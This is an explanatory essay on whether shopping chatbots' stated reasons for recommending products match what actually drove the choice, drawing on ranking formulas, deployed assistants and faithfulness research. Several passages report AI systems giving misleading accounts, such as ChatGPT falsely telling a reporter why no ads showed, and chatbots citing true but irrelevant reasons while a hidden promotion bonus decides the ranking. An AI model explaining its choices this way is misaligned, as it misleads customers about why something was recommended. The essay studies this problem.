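# Explaining a customer-service chatbot's recommendations: what a faithful explanation would require

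## How a customer-service chatbot comes to recommend a product

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show to a particular person. Online shops have used these systems since the late 1990s and streaming services since the 2000s, mostly to fill rows of pictures on a page. A conversational recommender works through dialogue. The person describes what they want, the system asks a question or suggests an item, and the suggestions change with the person's answers. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies of how people experience these systems. The early designs it describes joined a hand-written dialogue script to a conventional recommendation engine. Newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, to conduct the conversation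 and sometimes to choose the product.

Some shops now use the chatbot that tracks parcels and explains refunds to recommend products as well. The chatbot often gives a reason for its recommendation, such as "you liked similar items" or "customers rate it highly". Such a reason can be true, and even useful, without having played any part in how the system chose the product. A faithful explanation correctly states what made the system recommend the item. Whether a chatbot gives faithful explanations, and how anyone could check, depends on what happens between the customer's question and the chatbot's answer.

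### One recommendation, step by step

A customer of an electronics shop opens the chat window and types that she needs wireless headphones for the train. Ordinary software around the language model receives her message first and looks up her interaction history, which is whatever purchases, ratings, clicks, earlier chats and other information the shop has recorded about her. The history may be long, so the software often passes the model only a summary or the entries that look relevant.

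In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) propose a vocabulary for recommenders that work in several steps with memory and outside tools. They warn that outdated memories can skew later rankings and that a bad summary can distort a customer's profile. The true reason for a recommendation might then be a taste the customer dropped years ago, or one she never had.

Next, a component called the ranker scores catalogue items and passes a shortlist to the language model. A big shop has too many products for a language model to read through at every message, so the ranker, which needs less computation, narrows the catalogue first. The score is a single number that can combine anything the shop's engineers choose, such as how well the item fits the history, its average rating, its price and whether it is in stock. It can also include a bonus for a sponsored item, a product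 whose sale or display earns the operator an extra payment. Perhaps ten pairs of headphones make the shortlist. The ranker excludes the rest before the language model writes anything, so part of the answer to "why this pair?" lies outside the language model, in the ranker's scoring.

The operator (the shop, or whoever runs the chatbot for it) also gives the language model written instructions, called a system prompt, which the customer does not see. Most of the prompt may cover routine matters such as tone or the returns policy. But the operator can also include an instruction such as "mention our own brand first", which alone can determine a recommendation.

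The language model now receives one long text containing the system prompt, the history or its summary, the shortlist with some product data, and the conversation so far. It continues that text with a reply that names one pair of headphones and then gives a reason. The pair may be the first on the shortlist, or it may be the third because its description mentions noise cancelling and the customer mentioned a train.

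The model generates that last sentence in the same way as the rest of the reply, and nothing in this arrangement ensures that the sentence reflects the ranker's calculation. If the shortlist arrived as names and descriptions, without the scores and the inputs behind them, the language model's input lacks the information that a full answer would need. The model can still produce a fluent sentence about why the headphones suit the customer, because the product description and the history are enough for that.

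Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo divide the work among a "recommendation layer" that finds and ranks candidates, an "interaction layer" that handles dialogue and explanation, and an "orchestration layer" that manages memory, tools and checks. The product and the reason given for it therefore come from different layers. In their running example, a customer wants a Mickey Mouse birthday party, then adds that the food must be gluten-free, then asks for a bigger cake and some balloons. One component fetches past preferences and the state of the dialogue. Others search separately for cakes and for decorations, another checks that the results go together, and a final one ranks the items and can write an explanation for the customer. To explain faithfully why a particular cake was recommended, that final component would need information from all the others.

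Not every shop builds its chatbot this way, so the number of components in which the reason for a recommendation might lie varies a good deal. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, distinguishes systems in which the language model generates the recommendations from systems in which it only assists a conventional ranker, for instance by turning product descriptions into numbers the ranker can use. Adding components doesn't always improve the result. In a pilot test on Amazon shopping data, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo compared a single call to a language model with pipelines of several cooperating agents. On representative samples, the single call was hard to beat when cost and delay were also considered, and the extra agents helped mainly with customers whose histories were very mixed.

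### Three meanings of "trained on customer interactions"

A shop may well describe its chatbot as "trained on customer interactions", a phrase that covers three arrangements. The explanation "you liked similar items" would have to refer to something different in each.

It can mean that the shop has fitted its *ranker* to the purchases and ratings of many customers. The classic technique is collaborative filtering, which Wang and colleagues describe as the foundation of traditional recommenders: it looks for correlations among users, items and contexts in past interactions. A simple version compares products by who bought them. Suppose 200 customers bought a certain portable speaker, 50 bought a certain pair of headphones, and 40 bought both. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, divides the number who bought both by the square root of the product of the other two numbers:

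40 / √(200 × 50) = 40 / 100 = 0.40

The chatbot then suggests the headphones to someone who owns the speaker if 0.40 is high compared with the figures for other products. The calculation uses no information about what speakers or headphones are.

Larger systems usually give every customer and every product a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that multiplying a customer's list by a product's list, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a high total for products the customer bought or rated well. The same calculation then predicts how much the customer would like products they haven't tried. Engineers don't decide what the entries stand for, and many have no obvious meaning.

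Content-based filtering uses the products' features instead. If a customer has bought two pairs of wireless, over-ear, noise-cancelling headphones, the ranker looks for other products with those attributes. This method needs no data from other customers, which helps with a new product that nobody has bought yet. A shop can also combine the scores from both methods.

The explanation "you liked similar items" doesn't show which kind of filtering was used. Under content-based filtering, "similar" refers to shared features, which the shop could name. Under collaborative filtering, the explanation means something closer to "people who bought what you bought also bought this", and the two products may look nothing alike. The recommendation then depends only partly on the customer's own record, and the explanation leaves out the behaviour of the many other customers it also depends on.

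"Trained on customer interactions" can also mean that the operator has fine-tuned the *language model* on past chats. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of texts, here transcripts of chats between customers and staff, and it slightly changes the many numbers inside the model that determine its output. If the shop's staff used to steer people who asked about headphones towards one brand, the fine-tuned model may do so too. Such a recommendation comes from a tendency spread across those numbers, so an explanation can't point to a transcript in the prompt, and the customer's own chats may not have been among the training texts. The wording of the explanation could also come from fine-tuning. If staff often wrote "you'll like this, it's close to the one you had", the model may reproduce that phrase whether or not the customer's history affected the choice.

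In the third arrangement, the software pastes the customer's history into the prompt and the language model's internal numbers don't change, so the word "trained" is wrong. The reason for a recommendation could then lie in one line of text, such as "March: returned in-ear headphones, uncomfortable". This is the easiest case for checking explanations, because an engineer can read the line, delete it and run the request again. But the line's presence in the prompt doesn't show that it affected the answer, since a prompt may contain fifty such lines and most of them may have had no effect.

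A single chatbot can combine a ranker fitted to all customers' purchases, a language model tuned on past chats, and the individual customer's history in the prompt.

### What deployed assistants use, and what reasons they show

Amazon's shopping assistant is probably the closest large-scale match to the chatbot described here. Amazon launched it as Rufus and renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. According to Amazon, more than 300 million customers used it in 2025, and it draws on their preferences, shopping history and conversations, both on the shopping site and with the Alexa voice assistant. Something a customer says to Alexa can therefore affect a later product suggestion. In an earlier description, Amazon said that Rufus also helps with deliveries, returns and billing, and hands customers over to a human if needed. According to the same description, a router sends each query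 to one of several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model that draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the web. Amazon does not list customer chats among the custom model's sources. Personalization comes from what Amazon calls account memory, which is closer to a stored history than to training.

In two of Amazon's own illustrations, personal data affects the assistant's response in different ways. In the first, a customer has mentioned a golden retriever that sheds. When she asks about the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, the assistant highlights that it cleans up pet hair. The dog explains this emphasis but not why the Roomba came up, since the customer raised it herself. In the second, a customer has said that she prefers organic produce, and when she shops for a pasta recipe, the assistant puts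 organic tomatoes first. The two customers would hear similar reasons, "good for pet hair, and you have a dog" and "organic, as you prefer", although the data changed only the wording in the first case and the choice of product in the second. These illustrations describe how a company means its product to behave, so they are not evidence of how often it does.

Customers can also ask Amazon's assistant what information it has stored about them, and correct that information. This openness about stored data doesn't show which facts, if any, affected a given suggestion.

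ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, also recommends products. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in early December 2026, lists what goes into the selection: the query, the user's saved memories and standing instructions, product data such as price and description from outside providers, OpenAI's safety and product policies, and the responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. The last of these means that a product may be selected partly because of what the model learned in training, which no shopper can look up. The weight of each factor also depends on the request, so price counts for more if the user names a budget of $30. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes a separate feature for longer product searches, which asks clarifying questions and builds on past conversations.

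Some of the reasons ChatGPT displays are short labels on the product pictures, such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". The model generates these labels from whatever information is available to it, and OpenAI describes them as "not guarantees or verified statements". "Budget-friendly" may mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if cheaper products exist. A shopper who assumes that the label names a test the product passed could easily be mistaken.

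A shopper might also wonder whether payment affects the recommendations. OpenAI states on its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that product results are not ads. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI also stated there that its partnerships did not influence the results. By early December, it had removed that statement but kept the one about ads. The change in wording does not establish that the system changed, but it leaves shoppers with a narrower promise.

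ChatGPT shows ads below its answers to users of the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate system chooses the ads using the current conversation, the advertiser's text and targeting choices, the advertiser's bid and, if the user allows it, past chats and memory. Users can see why an ad appeared by opening the menu entry "About this ad". The chat model can't access the ad unless the user shares it, so it lacks the data to answer a user who asks "why am I seeing this?", though it may answer anyway. When a reporter from the trade publication AdExchanger asked ChatGPT why no ads were showing, it replied, with a chart, that ads ran only on mobile devices and the reporter was using a web browser. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that this was untrue. This is one anecdote, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives confident but unfounded explanations.

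Shops can now run their own chatbots inside these larger services. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI opened "Business Agents" to eligible online retailers and service firms in the United States. OpenAI tells retailers in *Businesses in ChatGPT* that the agent answers from their product and policy information, "using guidelines you control". Those guidelines serve as a system prompt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that the agents must identify themselves as AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. A business can also pay to have its agent appear as an ad, though OpenAI says that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends the business. Google offers shops a similar agent. According to Google's *Get started with Business Agent*, Gemini models answer customers' questions from the shop's product listings with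 Google and from additional business data, including the shop's website.

A customer can learn from documents like these which kinds of data may enter a recommendation, but not which of those data determined the one on her screen. The separation of ads from answers that OpenAI describes is a design choice, and a shop with its own ranker could technically add the payment directly to the score instead.

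### Two pairs of headphones

An invented shop that does this makes a convenient test case, because its ranker is simple enough for the cause of every recommendation to be open to inspection. The ranker scores each product with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to history + 0.3 × (average stars / 5) + 0.2 if promoted

Similarity to history is a number between 0 and 1 that could come from collaborative or content-based filtering. Average stars is the mean of all customers' ratings, which the formula divides by five to put it on the same scale. The last term is a flat bonus for a sponsored item. Real rankers have many more terms and usually learn their weights from data, but the problem already arises with three terms.

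The customer who wants headphones for the train gets a shortlist of two, A and B. Only the maker of A pays the shop for promotion.

| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to history | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average stars | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Promoted | yes | no |
| 0.5 × similarity | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 × (stars / 5) | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Promotion bonus | 0.200 | 0 |
| **Total score** | **0.770** | **0.676** |

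The ranker places headphones A first, and the language model follows that order. The chatbot recommends A "because you liked similar products and customers give it 4.5 stars".

The shop's data support both halves of that sentence. The customer's history is fairly similar to A, and A has a 4.5-star rating. But B is closer to her history and has a higher rating, and the chatbot did not recommend it. To investigate whether the reason the chatbot gave her is why it recommended A, one could remove the inputs one at a time and rescore the headphones, ask the chatbot to explain its choice, or look inside the model.

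## Explanation, justification and three ways a stated reason can be true

The chatbot recommends headphones A "because you liked similar products and customers give it 4.5 stars". This reason could be an account of how the shop's system arrived at A or an argument for buying A. Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, gave these two readings separate names. As Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) summarise the distinction in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, an explanation describes how the system generated a recommendation, and a justification describes why the item may appeal to the user. They add that researchers on recommender systems mostly use the two words interchangeably.

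One justification Halimeh and colleagues mention is that a film won a famous documentary award. The award may be a good reason to watch the film regardless of how the recommender chose it. By contrast, "This item is recommended based on your purchase history" is false if the system never used the purchase history.

The same statement can both explain and justify a recommendation. If a ranker picked headphones because they have noise cancelling, and the customer wants noise cancelling, then "they have noise cancelling" does both. A justification fails if the product lacks the feature or the customer doesn't care about it, while an explanation fails if the feature played no part in the choice. "You may like A because" reads as a justification and "we recommend A because" reads as an explanation, though few customers will notice the difference.

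### What a shop wants from a reason

Halimeh and colleagues restate Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff's widely cited list of seven aims for explanations. Transparency means telling people the rationale behind a recommendation, and scrutability means letting them correct the profile behind it. Effectiveness means helping people choose well, efficiency means helping them choose quickly, and persuasiveness means convincing them to consider the item. The other two aims are trust in the system and satisfaction with using it. Transparency and scrutability both require the real reason. Without it, a customer who tries to correct her profile may change an entry that didn't influence the recommendation, and she will go on getting the same recommendations. A shop can pursue the other five aims with a reason that had no influence on the recommendation.

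Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict whenever a product sounds better than it is. A formula in Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Persuasion*, a study of conversational recommenders for films, makes the conflict easy to see. The language model GPT-4 stood in for a user and rated its intention to watch a film from 1 to 5. It did so after seeing the title only ("before"), after reading the recommender's explanation ("after"), and after seeing full information about the film ("true"). The score is

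persuasiveness = 1 − (true − after) / (true − before)

Suppose a user rates an item 2 from its title alone and 4 with full information. An explanation that moves the rating to 4 scores 1 and leaves the user with the right level of interest. An explanation that moves it to 5 scores 1.5, because the formula counts overselling as a gain. Qin and colleagues score credibility separately, so an explanation that gains points by overselling can lose points for credibility.

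Wording can also steer people without false claims about the product. Halimeh and colleagues asked 529 people to choose among four instant coffees or four hotels that a recommender had matched to their stated preferences. Two of the four had an environmental credential, such as recyclable packaging. When the explanations left out the credential, 51% of people chose one of the two greener options, about what random choice would give. When the explanations mentioned it plainly, 54% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The figure rose to 69% when the explanation described the credential as a benefit to the world, and to 67% when it presented the credential as a reason other customers had chosen the product. A shop could use the same techniques for less harmless ends, such as promoting a sponsored item.

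Asking people whether an explanation is transparent doesn't solve this problem. Silva (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, describes an experiment by Krisztian Balog and Filip Radlinski in which paid workers wrote explanations aimed at one of the seven goals and rated the results. The ratings for the different goals were highly correlated. Either the writers could not write for a single goal or the readers could not tell the goals apart. A high transparency score may therefore reflect little more than people liking the text. Halimeh and colleagues mention earlier findings that some users feel a sense of transparency and trust without consulting the explanations, as long as they know explanations are available.

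### True about the product, the customer or the system

A chatbot's stated reason for recommending a product, such as "it has 4.5 stars and you liked similar products", can be true in three ways, and each needs its own check. Factual correctness means that the reason agrees with the product data, which must list the 4.5-star rating. Preference consistency means that it agrees with the customer's recorded tastes, which must show that she liked similar products. Faithfulness means that those facts made the system recommend the product.

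The usual definition of faithfulness comes from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg on language-processing systems. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, restate it by saying that an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. They contrast this with plausibility, which is coherence with human reasoning. Plausibility depends on the reader and faithfulness depends on the model, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other, however carefully someone reads the explanation.

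The three kinds of truth are independent. The invented cases below all concern headphones A, and a dash means the reason contains no claim of that kind.

| Reason given, and the circumstances | Product | Customer | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 4.5 stars." The ranker used last month's figure, and the product page now shows 3.9. | false | – | true |
| "It has deep bass, which you like." It does, but she has returned two bass-heavy pairs, and the ranker holds no data on bass. | true | false | false |
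| "It has noise cancelling, which you like." Both parts are right, but the ranker only compares who bought what. | true | true | false |
| "Its maker pays us to promote it." This added 0.2 to the score. | – | – | true |

In the first case, the explanation is faithful even though it contains a falsehood, because the ranker did use the figure 4.5. A customer who is told this can compare the figure with the product page and find the error. The explanation in the last case is also faithful as far as it goes, but it gives her no reason to want the headphones.

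An explanation checked against records can also repeat their mistakes. If a customer's brother bought three gaming headsets through her account, "you like gaming headsets" matches her purchase records but is wrong about her tastes.

Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) discuss a case much like the noise-cancelling one in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*. They argue that explanations need "broad truthfulness", which combines factuality with faithfulness, and illustrate it with two hypothetical recommendations of the film *The Bourne Identity*. In the first, the system uses collaborative filtering. The explanation given is that the film is an action movie with a spy protagonist, similar to the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films the user prefers. Maes and colleagues accept these facts but object that the reason belongs to content-based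 filtering, which this system did not use. In their corrected explanation, the reason is that users who liked such films also liked this one. In the second example, a content-based system gives the right type of reason but gets a fact about the films' setting wrong.

Even the corrected explanation keeps the words "action movies with a spy protagonist", although a pure collaborative filter has no data on genres or protagonists. A stricter version would only name the films. Maes and colleagues would probably allow the looser one, because they hold that a faithful explanation may simplify and omit non-essential information. They also suggest that a shop might deliberately give the wrong type of reason because it can make the system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy. For example, "This is a spy film" sounds less intrusive than "we compared you with thousands of other people".

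The chatbot's original sentence about headphones A passes the first two checks, since the shop's data support both halves of it. Faithfulness is harder to judge, because both stated reasons did enter the calculation. But without the promotion bonus, A would have scored only 0.570, against 0.676 for B, so the bonus reversed the order of the two products. Leaving out the exact weight of the star rating would be a harmless simplification, but leaving out the bonus gives a false impression of why the chatbot recommended A over B.

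### Explanations that imitate reviews

A chatbot can say "customers rate it highly" using only a number from the product data. Longer reasons, such as "comfortable, and great on a noisy train", need another source, and the obvious one is customer reviews. For several years, researchers trained models to write such text directly. *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) describes the usual design, in which a model receives a user and a product and predicts both the rating the user would give and the review they would write. The system then shows the predicted review as the explanation of the predicted rating.

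During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers to make an error as small as possible. For one past review, the error is roughly

(predicted rating − actual rating)² − log(probability the model gives to the actual review)

The first part shrinks as the rating prediction improves, and the second shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to the words the customer wrote. Neither part compares the text with the calculation that produced the rating. The model learns from the reviews how customers talk about products they have bought. It can't learn from them why an item ranked first, because customers wrote them after using the products and never saw the ranker's scores.

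The standard quality measures had the same problem, because they counted how many words the generated text shared with the real review. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the real review praises a hotel's "great service" and the generated text praises its "great cookies". The generated text scores highly because only one word differs, even though it gives a different reason for liking the hotel.

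They then tested four such models on film reviews from Amazon and reviews from TripAdvisor and Yelp. In one test, they had another program rewrite favourable reviews as unfavourable. A model whose text reflected its favourable rating should give the original review a higher probability than the reversed one, and guessing would be right half the time. PETER, one of the stronger models, scored 60% on the Amazon data, 47% on TripAdvisor and 49% on Yelp. PEPLER, which built on the early language model GPT-2, scored 70% and 63% on the first two but 21% on Yelp. It also predicted ratings less accurately than its rivals, so its better scores on two of the datasets may reflect better modelling of English more than a closer link between its text and its ratings.

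The models did better on another test, in which the tone of the generated text generally matched the predicted rating. All these tests are indirect. They can expose behaviour that a faithful explainer would not show, but a model could pass them without being faithful. The models are also tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the mismatch between reviews and reasons does not depend on model size, and a larger model trained on the same reviews would reproduce it in more fluent text.

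### True facts, wrong customer

Newer systems usually look up facts about the product first and then have a language model write an explanation from them. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the facts it uses may not matter to the customer. In *Beyond Factual Correctness*, Wang (2026) describes someone who has always watched gentle, comforting films. The system suggests a prison drama, which might suit this viewer because it is about hope and redemption, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. The description is accurate, but suffering is what this viewer has avoided in films. Wang calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation.

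To measure the problem, Wang extracts the features that an explanation mentions and calculates two shares. The first is the share of features that the product does not have. The second is the share that neither match nor resemble in meaning anything the customer has praised before, as judged by a program that compares phrases. Suppose the chatbot describes a pair of headphones as wireless, noise-cancelling, bass-heavy and waterproof. If only "waterproof" is false, the first share is 0.25. If the customer has praised wireless and noise-cancelling headphones but nothing resembling bass or waterproofing, the second share is 0.50.

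Wang compared several systems, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model. The table gives the average shares for G-Refer, an existing system that retrieves linked facts, and for Wang's system, PURE. Lower shares are better.

| | G-Refer: false | G-Refer: doesn't fit customer | PURE: false | PURE: doesn't fit customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.112 | 0.455 | 0.098 | 0.168 |
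| Amazon films and TV | 0.095 | 0.315 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| Yelp | 0.186 | 0.552 | 0.073 | 0.121 |

In explanations of book recommendations, G-Refer got about one feature in nine wrong, but nearly half of its features had no support in the customer's tastes, and fact-checking would have missed most of these. In one of Wang's examples, a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* is recommended the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*. G-Refer's explanation focuses on the stress of modern office culture, while PURE's mentions inner growth and the comfort of finding connection.

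PURE gets its better results by choosing its facts more carefully. It looks for chains that lead from something in the customer's history, through a shared theme or person, to the recommended item. It drops chains that are too generic, keeps the five best and has the language model write the explanation from those. When Wang switched off this selection on the book data, the share of false features rose only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.115, while the share that didn't fit the customer rose from 0.168 to 0.385. Fifteen graduate students also judged 450 pairs of explanations. Where they clearly preferred one for its fit with the user's tastes, Wang's measure matched their choice about 93% of the time.

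PURE, however, starts its search for chains from the item it has to explain. It looks for the parts of the customer's past that can best be linked to this item, and it would run the same search if the item were there because of a promotion bonus. PURE is therefore good at finding justifications. It could even make an unfaithful reason harder to spot, because the reason may fit the customer well, whereas an explanation about office stress might have made the reader of *Little Women* suspicious.

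### One word for several measurements

Wang calls both of these shares "faithfulness", acknowledging earlier work on faithfulness to the model and proposing to extend the word to the user's preferences. Mehta (2026) uses the word in two different senses in *HELM*, a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models. Expert raters judge whether the explanation accurately reflects the rationale for the recommendation, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The automated measure of the same name instead measures factual correctness. It is the proportion of claims that match the item's metadata, meaning stored facts such as a film's director or a restaurant's location.

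In Mehta's results, experts gave GPT-4's explanations 4.02 out of 5 for faithfulness, the highest score of any system, although 18.3% of those explanations contained factual errors about the item. A conventional collaborative filter with fill-in-the-blank explanations got 97.1% of its facts right, but the experts gave it only 3.78. If experts can overlook errors that a database lookup finds, they are unlikely to do better with the ranker's reasons, which they can't look up. The 97.1% doesn't show that the templates gave the filter's actual reasons either. A template that correctly names a film's genre passes the metadata check even if the filter never used the genre, which is the same problem as in the *Bourne Identity* example.

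Qin and colleagues call agreement with the facts "credibility" rather than faithfulness, but one of the persuasive strategies in their system consists of "faithfully presenting the logic and reasoning process of the system", for instance by describing how a film's genre matches the user's taste. A separate retrieval program picks the film, and ChatGPT writes the explanation from the conversation and the film's details, so its account of the retrieval program's logic can only be a guess. Qin and colleagues traced false claims to the language models' tendency to match what the user had said earlier in the conversation instead of describing the item accurately. For example, a user who asks for a comedy may be told that *Mission: Impossible* is one.

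A "faithfulness" score can measure faithfulness to the system only if it could change had a completely different ranker picked the same item and the explanation stayed the same. Wang's two shares and Mehta's automated check would not change, so they measure something else.

### Reasons for films that nobody chose

Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2024) designed the study in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems* to find out what people think of personalised explanations, but it also bears on whether a shop's customers would notice an unfaithful reason by themselves. In June 2023, 94 people each named three films they liked and three they disliked, then received four recommendations. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, picked two of the films based on that person's answers. The software drew the other two at random from 594 popular films.

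GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations for all four films, each in a separate request. For half of them it received the person's likes and dislikes and could refer to them, while for the rest it received only the film and wrote a generic text. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well each explanation matched their taste in films, how much it helped them judge the film and how convincing it was.

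People preferred the films GPT-3.5 had picked by about half a point. But for those films, explanations that cited the person's own tastes did not feel significantly more personal than generic ones, and they were no more helpful or convincing overall. The one advantage Silva and colleagues found was that the personalised explanations were more helpful for films a person didn't know.

The most revealing finding is the exception to the main result. Citing a person's tastes made an explanation feel more personal than a generic one, but only when the film was one of the random ones. Those tastes could not have been the reason for the pick. The true explanation would have been that the system drew the film at random from 594 popular ones. Participants had no way of knowing this, though they did rate the explanations for the random films lower overall, as less personal, less helpful and less convincing.

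GPT-3.5 is an old model and 94 people is a modest sample. A newer model might write personalised explanations that people consistently find more personal. That would not help them detect a random pick and might make it harder. In a follow-up experiment with newer models, Silva tested faithfulness directly by comparing the past items that an explanation cited with those that had influenced the choice.

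### Is a good justification enough?

The shop's owner could accept all of this and see no problem. The customer wanted headphones for the train, the chatbot gave her two true facts that matter to her, and she can send the headphones back if she dislikes them. Put as an argument, the owner's case has four premises:

1. A customer who asks "why this one?" wants to decide whether to buy it.
2. That decision depends on whether the product suits her.
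3. True facts about the product and her tastes show whether it suits her.
4. How the system found the product doesn't change those facts.

If all four hold, a true and relevant justification gives her everything she needs.

Agarwal and colleagues provide some support for this view. They imagine a student who asks a language model for the value of 5 factorial (5!). The model may have memorised the answer, and telling the student so would be faithful but useless. The explanation "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" would teach the student something, whether or not the model calculated it that way. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that medicine, finance and law require faithful explanations, while plausible ones are often enough for teaching and conversation. Recommending headphones also seems to be a low-stakes use.

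The student can check the multiplication, which proves the answer, and forget about the model. The customer can't do the same, because "Similar to what you liked, with 4.5 stars" does not prove that A is the pair to buy. To get from those reasons to that conclusion, she assumes that the system compared the options on her behalf, so it matters how the system found the product.

The premise that she only wants to decide about this purchase is also doubtful. She may want to know whether to trust the chatbot next time, or which entry in her profile keeps producing gaming headsets. The owner can answer that she could correct her profile on a settings page, and Amazon's assistant already lets customers see and correct what it has stored about them. But a settings page helps only if she knows which entry to correct, and she needs the real cause of the recommendation to know that.

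There is a subtler difficulty with the idea that true facts show whether the product suits her. The chatbot selects which facts to mention, and nearly every product has something going for it. Suppose half of the shop's headphones would suit her. Suppose also that the language model can find a true fact that matches her tastes for 95 out of 100 suitable pairs and for 90 out of 100 unsuitable ones. Hearing such a fact should then raise her estimate that the pair suits her from 50% to

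95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%

The figures are invented, but GPT-3.5 easily wrote taste-based reasons for randomly chosen films. A justification that the chatbot could have produced for almost anything is weak evidence, even if it is true. If it sounds like an explanation, the customer will probably give it more weight than it deserves.

Maes and colleagues warn that, across many customers, this could create unfounded trust and an "illusion of transparency", and shift more power from users to the companies that run the platforms. They also cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and others in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could persuade people more than accurate and honest ones. That experiment concerned falsehoods, whereas the facts about headphones A are true. But the customer still falsely believes that A came first because it fits her best, when by the shop's own figures B fits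 her better.

The owner's argument works for a chatbot that offers its reasons only as justifications, such as one that says, "A has noise cancelling, which helps on trains. I can't tell you why it came first." It also works for a customer who compares ten pairs herself and treats the chatbot as one more source of facts. But customers usually ask a shop's chatbot so that they don't have to compare ten pairs, and those customers are relying on the ranking itself.

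## Whether the recommendation would change without the stated reason

A customer who relies on the shop's ranking needs a reason that affected it. One can test a stated reason by removing it and checking whether the chatbot still recommends the same product. The invented shop's formula is short enough to do this by hand. Removing an input means setting its term to zero for both pairs of headphones and recalculating the scores.

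| Removed | Headphones A | Headphones B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.770 | 0.676 | A |
| Purchase history | 0.470 | 0.276 | A |
| Star ratings | 0.500 | 0.400 | A |
| History and ratings | 0.200 | 0 | A |
| Promotion bonus | 0.570 | 0.676 | B |

The chatbot gave the history and the ratings as its reasons for recommending A, but A still comes first if either or both are removed. Removing the promotion, which the chatbot didn't mention, puts B first. A's lead over B grows from 0.094 to 0.194 without the history and to 0.100 without the ratings, because B scores higher on both.

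A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose removal would have changed the recommendation. Most research considers only the customer's history. Write H for that history and top_K(H) for the K products the system recommends from it. A counterfactual explanation of product i is then a smallest set C, taken from H, such that

i is not in top_K(H without C)

K is 1 for a chatbot that names one product and 5 for a page that shows five. If the inputs are the three terms of the headphones formula, the only counterfactual explanation of A is the promotion bonus.

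This form of explanation has some legal backing. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that it can be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result (judgment quoted in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025).

### Searching a long history

One can try all eight combinations of three inputs, but a history of 100 purchases has about 10^30 combinations, so a practical method has to guess which purchases to try first. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) introduced ACCENT, a method that does this for neural-network recommenders.

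ACCENT starts with the recommended film and one possible replacement, taken from the films just below it in the ranking. For each film in the person's history, it estimates how much the gap between the two scores would shrink without that film. Suppose the gap is 0.10, and the three most influential films would shrink it by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. The first two add up to 0.11, which is more than the gap, so they form a candidate explanation. ACCENT repeats this for each possible replacement and keeps the smallest set it finds. In one example, its explanation is that the system recommended *The Godfather Part II* because the person had watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*. Without those two films in the history, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil*.

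The main idea is to rank inputs by their effect on the gap between the two scores. Tran and colleagues also tried ranking the films by their effect on the recommended film's own score, and the resulting explanations were about one and a half to two times as long. The headphones example shows why the two rankings differ. The history adds 0.300 to A's score, more than any other input does, but it adds 0.400 to B's score, so it reduces A's lead by 0.100.

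ACCENT uses influence functions to estimate the effect of each deletion without retraining the recommender. To check the estimates, Tran and colleagues retrained it without the films in the explanation for each of 452 people in a public set of film ratings. The predicted replacement took first place in 57% of cases with one recommender and 82% with another. So for the first recommender, more than four in ten statements of the form "without these films, you would have got that one" were false. One cause is that ACCENT adds up the effects of single deletions, which can overstate the effect of deleting several films together. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining after each search and adding more films if the first set fails.

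A search for a counterfactual explanation sometimes finds none. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, Hasami and Mansoury (2025) ran ACCENT for 500 people in each of two datasets, all with unusually niche or unusually mainstream tastes. ACCENT found no explanation in 15% of cases for films and 27% for video games. A shop's chatbot would need to tell those customers something else.

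ACCENT searches only the customer's history, which is a more serious limit for a shop. It could never return the promotion bonus as the reason for a recommendation, however large the bonus was.

### Deleting a purchase from the record or from the training data

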